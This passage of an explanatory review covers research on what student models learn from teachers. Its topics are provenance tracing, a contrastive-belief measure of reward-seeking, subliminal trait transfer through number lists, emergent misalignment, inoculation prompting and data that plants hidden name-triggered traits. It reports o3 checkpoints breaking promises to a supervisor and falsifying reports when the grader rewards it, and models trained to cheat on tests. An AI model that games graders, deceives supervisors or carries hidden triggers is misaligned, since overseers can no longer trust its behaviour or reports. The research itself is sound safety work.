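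A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A two-token sentence with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The method sorts sentences by the differences between the three models, as in these invented examples:

| Teacher | Student before | Student after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Shared |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.60 | From the teacher |
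| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | From the student |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.70 | Boosted by training |

The trained students wrote teacher-like sentences on new problems, especially early in a solution, where they analysed the question and planned what to do. Teacher-like and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 per cent of the output on average. In the two smaller students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, correct solutions contained a larger share of teacher-like sentences and a smaller share of boosted ones than incorrect solutions did, so training had apparently strengthened some unhelpful old habits.

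Liu and colleagues checked the method by comparing a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with the wrong teacher, GPT-OSS 120B. The share of teacher sentences fell to the lowest of the four, so the label doesn't simply mark any sentence to which a strong model assigns high probability.

They also used the idea to choose training data. For each question, they picked the solution with the most sentences to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the untrained student did. Across four teacher-student pairs, this raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over random choice, and it beat GRAPE, which favours solutions to which the student already assigns a high probability. But counting sentences also favours long solutions, so some of the gain may come from length.

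Provenance tracing shows which model's writing a sentence resembles, but not whether the student understands the sentence. A student might learn to write "Let me check this" as often as its teacher does without checking anything, and the method would still label the sentence as the teacher's. The link between teacher sentences and correct answers is also only a correlation, and easier problems may produce more of both.

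### Changing what the student believes about the grader

A student trained by reward can learn a more general shortcut, which is to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that follows the developers' intentions. To tell them apart, the researchers needed a case where the grader rewards something the developers don't want. They did not describe such a case in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test.

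Instead, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in Python, and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

gap = how often the first copy uses the style its grader rewards − how often the second copy uses that same style.

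A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to include both preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Following the grader then looked the same as serving the user. The documents also never describe a model acting on these preferences, because the student could then imitate it.

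To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and point out that the model had moved towards users compared with the original model. But a method biased towards the grader could produce the same result, so changes in the gap between the grader and users are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

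They then tested checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then finish its work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
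|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same was true in a second task, about falsifying reports. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly favored the grader's preferences as training went on, while their preferences among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. This contrast makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better.

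Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average gap in one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS 120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained both models to cheat, so Højmark and colleagues had not chosen the training to suit their measure.

The evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning comes from a single run of one model family. The researchers also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. If the method shows no gap in a new model, the model may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

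### Whether the reasons matter if the results are good

The argument for judging a student by its results alone depends on broad testing. A shortcut that fails often enough to matter should lower the student's score on a sufficiently varied set of realistic tasks, even if nobody guessed the shortcut in advance. HANS, by contrast, could detect only the three shortcuts its designers had thought of. Some of its sentences, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", are also so unusual that failing on them may matter little to users.

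Those who favour judging a student by its results can also argue that nobody directly observes which rule it uses. Conflict cases and changed vocabularies are further tests of behaviour, and even an intervention on activations counts as evidence only if it changes the output. On this view, saying that a student has learned the right rule means only that it passed more tests, and the effort might be better spent on a larger test set.

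We need to study which rule a student has learned because no test covers every case it will meet. In the question-forming experiment, students with perfect scores on the ordinary test got either all or none of the conflict cases right. If we know that a student moves the first auxiliary verb, we can predict which new sentences it will get wrong. We can't predict this from a perfect score on the ordinary test, no matter how many questions of the same kind we add.

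Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeker may stop doing what its developers want when no one is grading it. It may still do well on every test of honesty, because each test has a grader. Training it to stop some bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader in that training rewards. More graded tests don't solve this, because none of them shows what the student does when it thinks no one is grading.

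The disagreement is mostly about how closely the test resembles the student's later work, and whether the student can tell the two apart. If a model sorts customer emails and staff check a fresh random sample every week, those results are enough. If it works for days without supervision, its untested behaviour is the main risk, and results on short tasks predict that behaviour poorly. Even in that case, evidence about the model's reasons has limits, and Højmark and colleagues say that their results hold only for the kinds of coding task they tried.

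Researchers can make claims about causes more reliable by writing down what each explanation predicts before running the next test. Xu did this with the invented battery rules. The preferred explanation correctly predicted that the gap on two-stage questions would remain when the numbers were new, but two of its later predictions failed. Xu therefore leaves open which property of the training answers caused the gap.

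## Traits that pass from teacher to student unnoticed

A student can pick up traits that even a careful reader of its training data would not suspect, such as a preference for owls learned from lists of numbers.

### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

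1. The researchers give a language model a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, fine-tunes on the remaining lists.
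5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Preferences also passed through computer code and written-out maths. Teachers fine-tuned to give harmful answers passed on this tendency through number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

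Two further tests narrowed down the cause. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers among all the answers, keeping the numbers but destroying their order, the effect shrank sharply. In the second test, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model and the student a Qwen model, and Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the student did not acquire the teacher's preference for owls. If the lists contained a hidden signal that any model could learn from, Qwen should have acquired the preference too.

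### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns a teacher whose weights have moved a short distance from the student's. Let Δ be that move, and let J describe how the outputs on number prompts change with the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. One step of training the student to match the teacher moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate, so

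(student's step) · Δ = η‖JΔ‖².

This can't be negative. Whatever text the two models process, the student's first step goes partly in the direction the teacher moved, unless that move left the teacher's outputs on the text unchanged.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, both 0. The model's output on number prompts is the sum of the weights, and its score for owls is the second weight alone. Training on owls then moves the teacher's weights to 0.2 and 1, so its number output is 1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, one step of training on that output moves both of the student's weights to 0.12. The student's owl score rises from 0 to 0.12, although it has trained only on numbers. If the student were a different model, whose owl score was the first weight minus twice the second, the same step would lower that score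 to −0.12.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step of training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, therefore followed a small image classifier through its whole training. The network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55.3 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

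At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, but they agreed slightly in 78 per cent of steps. When the researchers removed the shared part from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, but the student still copied the three outputs as well as before.

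The argument doesn't strictly cover a teacher that has only a prompt, because its weights haven't changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, students acquired almost none of the preference. They also tested 16 animals with Qwen 2.5 7B. For four of them, adding the vector directly never made the model choose the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

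### What in the data carries the trait

A teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would write the same next token at most positions in a list. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the teacher's preference mostly stops passing to the student when the student's loss leaves out the rare positions where the two teachers differ.

The role of the numbers' order is less clear. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a teacher began its answers with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In small Pythia models, these lists passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. In OLMo models, they passed on only 5 to 36 per cent, closer to Cloud and colleagues' shuffling result. The signal evidently takes different forms in different models.

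A trait can arise even without text from a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note of November 2026, Long and Paulo trained students on uniformly random numbers. They calculated how each number influenced the student's answer about its favourite animal, using the same kind of first-order estimate that teachers use to select training data. Leaving chosen numbers out of the loss changed the favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between copies of one model pretrained with different seeds. A teacher that only selects data can therefore also pass on a trait.

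### When a trait crosses to another model

Tang and colleagues tested whether the shared starting point is really necessary. They trained many students under different settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, whose number lists came from a model without the preference:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
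|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting point, but the effect is usually much weaker. In Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

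Transfer between models was more reliable when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is partly because those probabilities include the ones for animal names, even when the text contains none. In a related test that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, removing the animal names from the loss left almost no transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

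Selected data can also carry a trait from one model family to another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selects from existing pairs of better and worse answers. It measures how much a prompt, such as an instruction to flatter the user, strengthens the teacher's preference for the better answer, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. Students from different models became more sycophantic after training on these pairs than on randomly selected ones.

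### Filters and paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher could pass on a trait without choosing the content. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano prompted to love a certain animal, paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with the animal. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt. The effects for wolves and elephants were under three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

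The result hardly changed when the sentences insulted the animal. Students trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of claims such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" gained 18.1 points. Training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same claims produced no significant change, so frequent mention of dolphins can't explain the gain.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied harmful behaviour instead of animal preferences. They trained teachers based on Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful answers, had them answer harmless questions, and filtered out any harmful answers. Students trained on the remaining answers gave harmful answers to 57.6 per cent of test questions, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model. The kind of data affected how much of the trait passed to the students. When the teachers answered maths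 problems instead, the figure was 25.6 per cent, even though there were more than six times as many examples.

Skills can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer general questions unrelated to spelling. Training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6 per cent. This makes teaching harder to study, because a student can improve at a task through its resemblance to the teacher, even if its training data contains nothing about the task.

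These effects can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues worked with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. In one experiment, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 12.9 per cent, close to the 8.9 per cent before training. The effect also depended on the number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia by training all the weights.

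*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find and block a trait without knowing in advance what it is. Its experiments cover only one model, and the method assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

The data in subliminal learning looks harmless, whereas in emergent misalignment a reader can see that the examples are bad but not how far their effect will spread. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code could then endorse extremist politics, misogyny and rule by AI. Other narrow data has similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

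Askin and colleagues tested how this misalignment spreads, using twelve sets of harmful examples, one for each combination of three subjects and four tasks. It spread more easily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A developer who trains a model on medical advice should therefore check its financial advice as well as its medical summaries. Good examples from almost any of the twelve combinations brought the misalignment close to zero.

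### The reason attached to an example

A model can learn different things from the same answer depending on the request before it. Betley and colleagues also made a version of the insecure-code data in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The answers were identical to those in the original data, but models trained on this version looked well behaved in standard tests.

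In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training prompt that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that this works because the instruction leaves the student with less to learn. Suppose the original model gives a bad answer a probability of 1 per cent after an ordinary prompt and 40 per cent after a prompt that requests it. The request lowers the loss on that answer from 4.6 to 0.9, so training pushes the student less towards behaving badly in general.

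But the behaviour may only be hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on the "educational" code became misaligned again when the test prompt had a similar educational framing. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the context for bad behaviour, and even prompts that negated the word often triggered the behaviour.

Adding harmless data can make a hidden trait stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. A new student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone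 did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the first set, the German signal always comes with both the name and the number task, and the student links the signal mainly to the task. The ordinary lists contain the task without the signal, so the student links the signal to the name instead. A developer who tests each batch of data separately could therefore approve both and still produce a student with a hidden trait.

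### Testing the student as well as the data

Developers therefore need to test the student after it has trained on the complete mix, using both ordinary prompts and ones that resemble the training data. They also need to test for traits beyond those the teacher is known to have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

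To find out how a trait reached the student, we can train four students and compare them, as in this invented example:

| Share of answers that show the trait | Data from the suspect teacher | Same prompts, answered by a neutral teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student from the teacher's starting model | 60% | 12% |
| Student from a different starting model | 15% | 14% |

The suspect teacher's data adds 48 points in the first row and one in the second. This suggests that the trait depends on patterns specific to one model, which someone reading the data is unlikely to find. If the trait rose by similar amounts in both rows, the content of the data would be a more likely cause, and rereading it would be worthwhile.

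A low score from the second student is informative only if that model can learn the trait. Training a separate copy of it on examples that openly express the trait would check this. Even then, a low score doesn't show that the data is safe to use with the first model. If the second student has learned the intended skill equally well, the developer may be better off using it instead.
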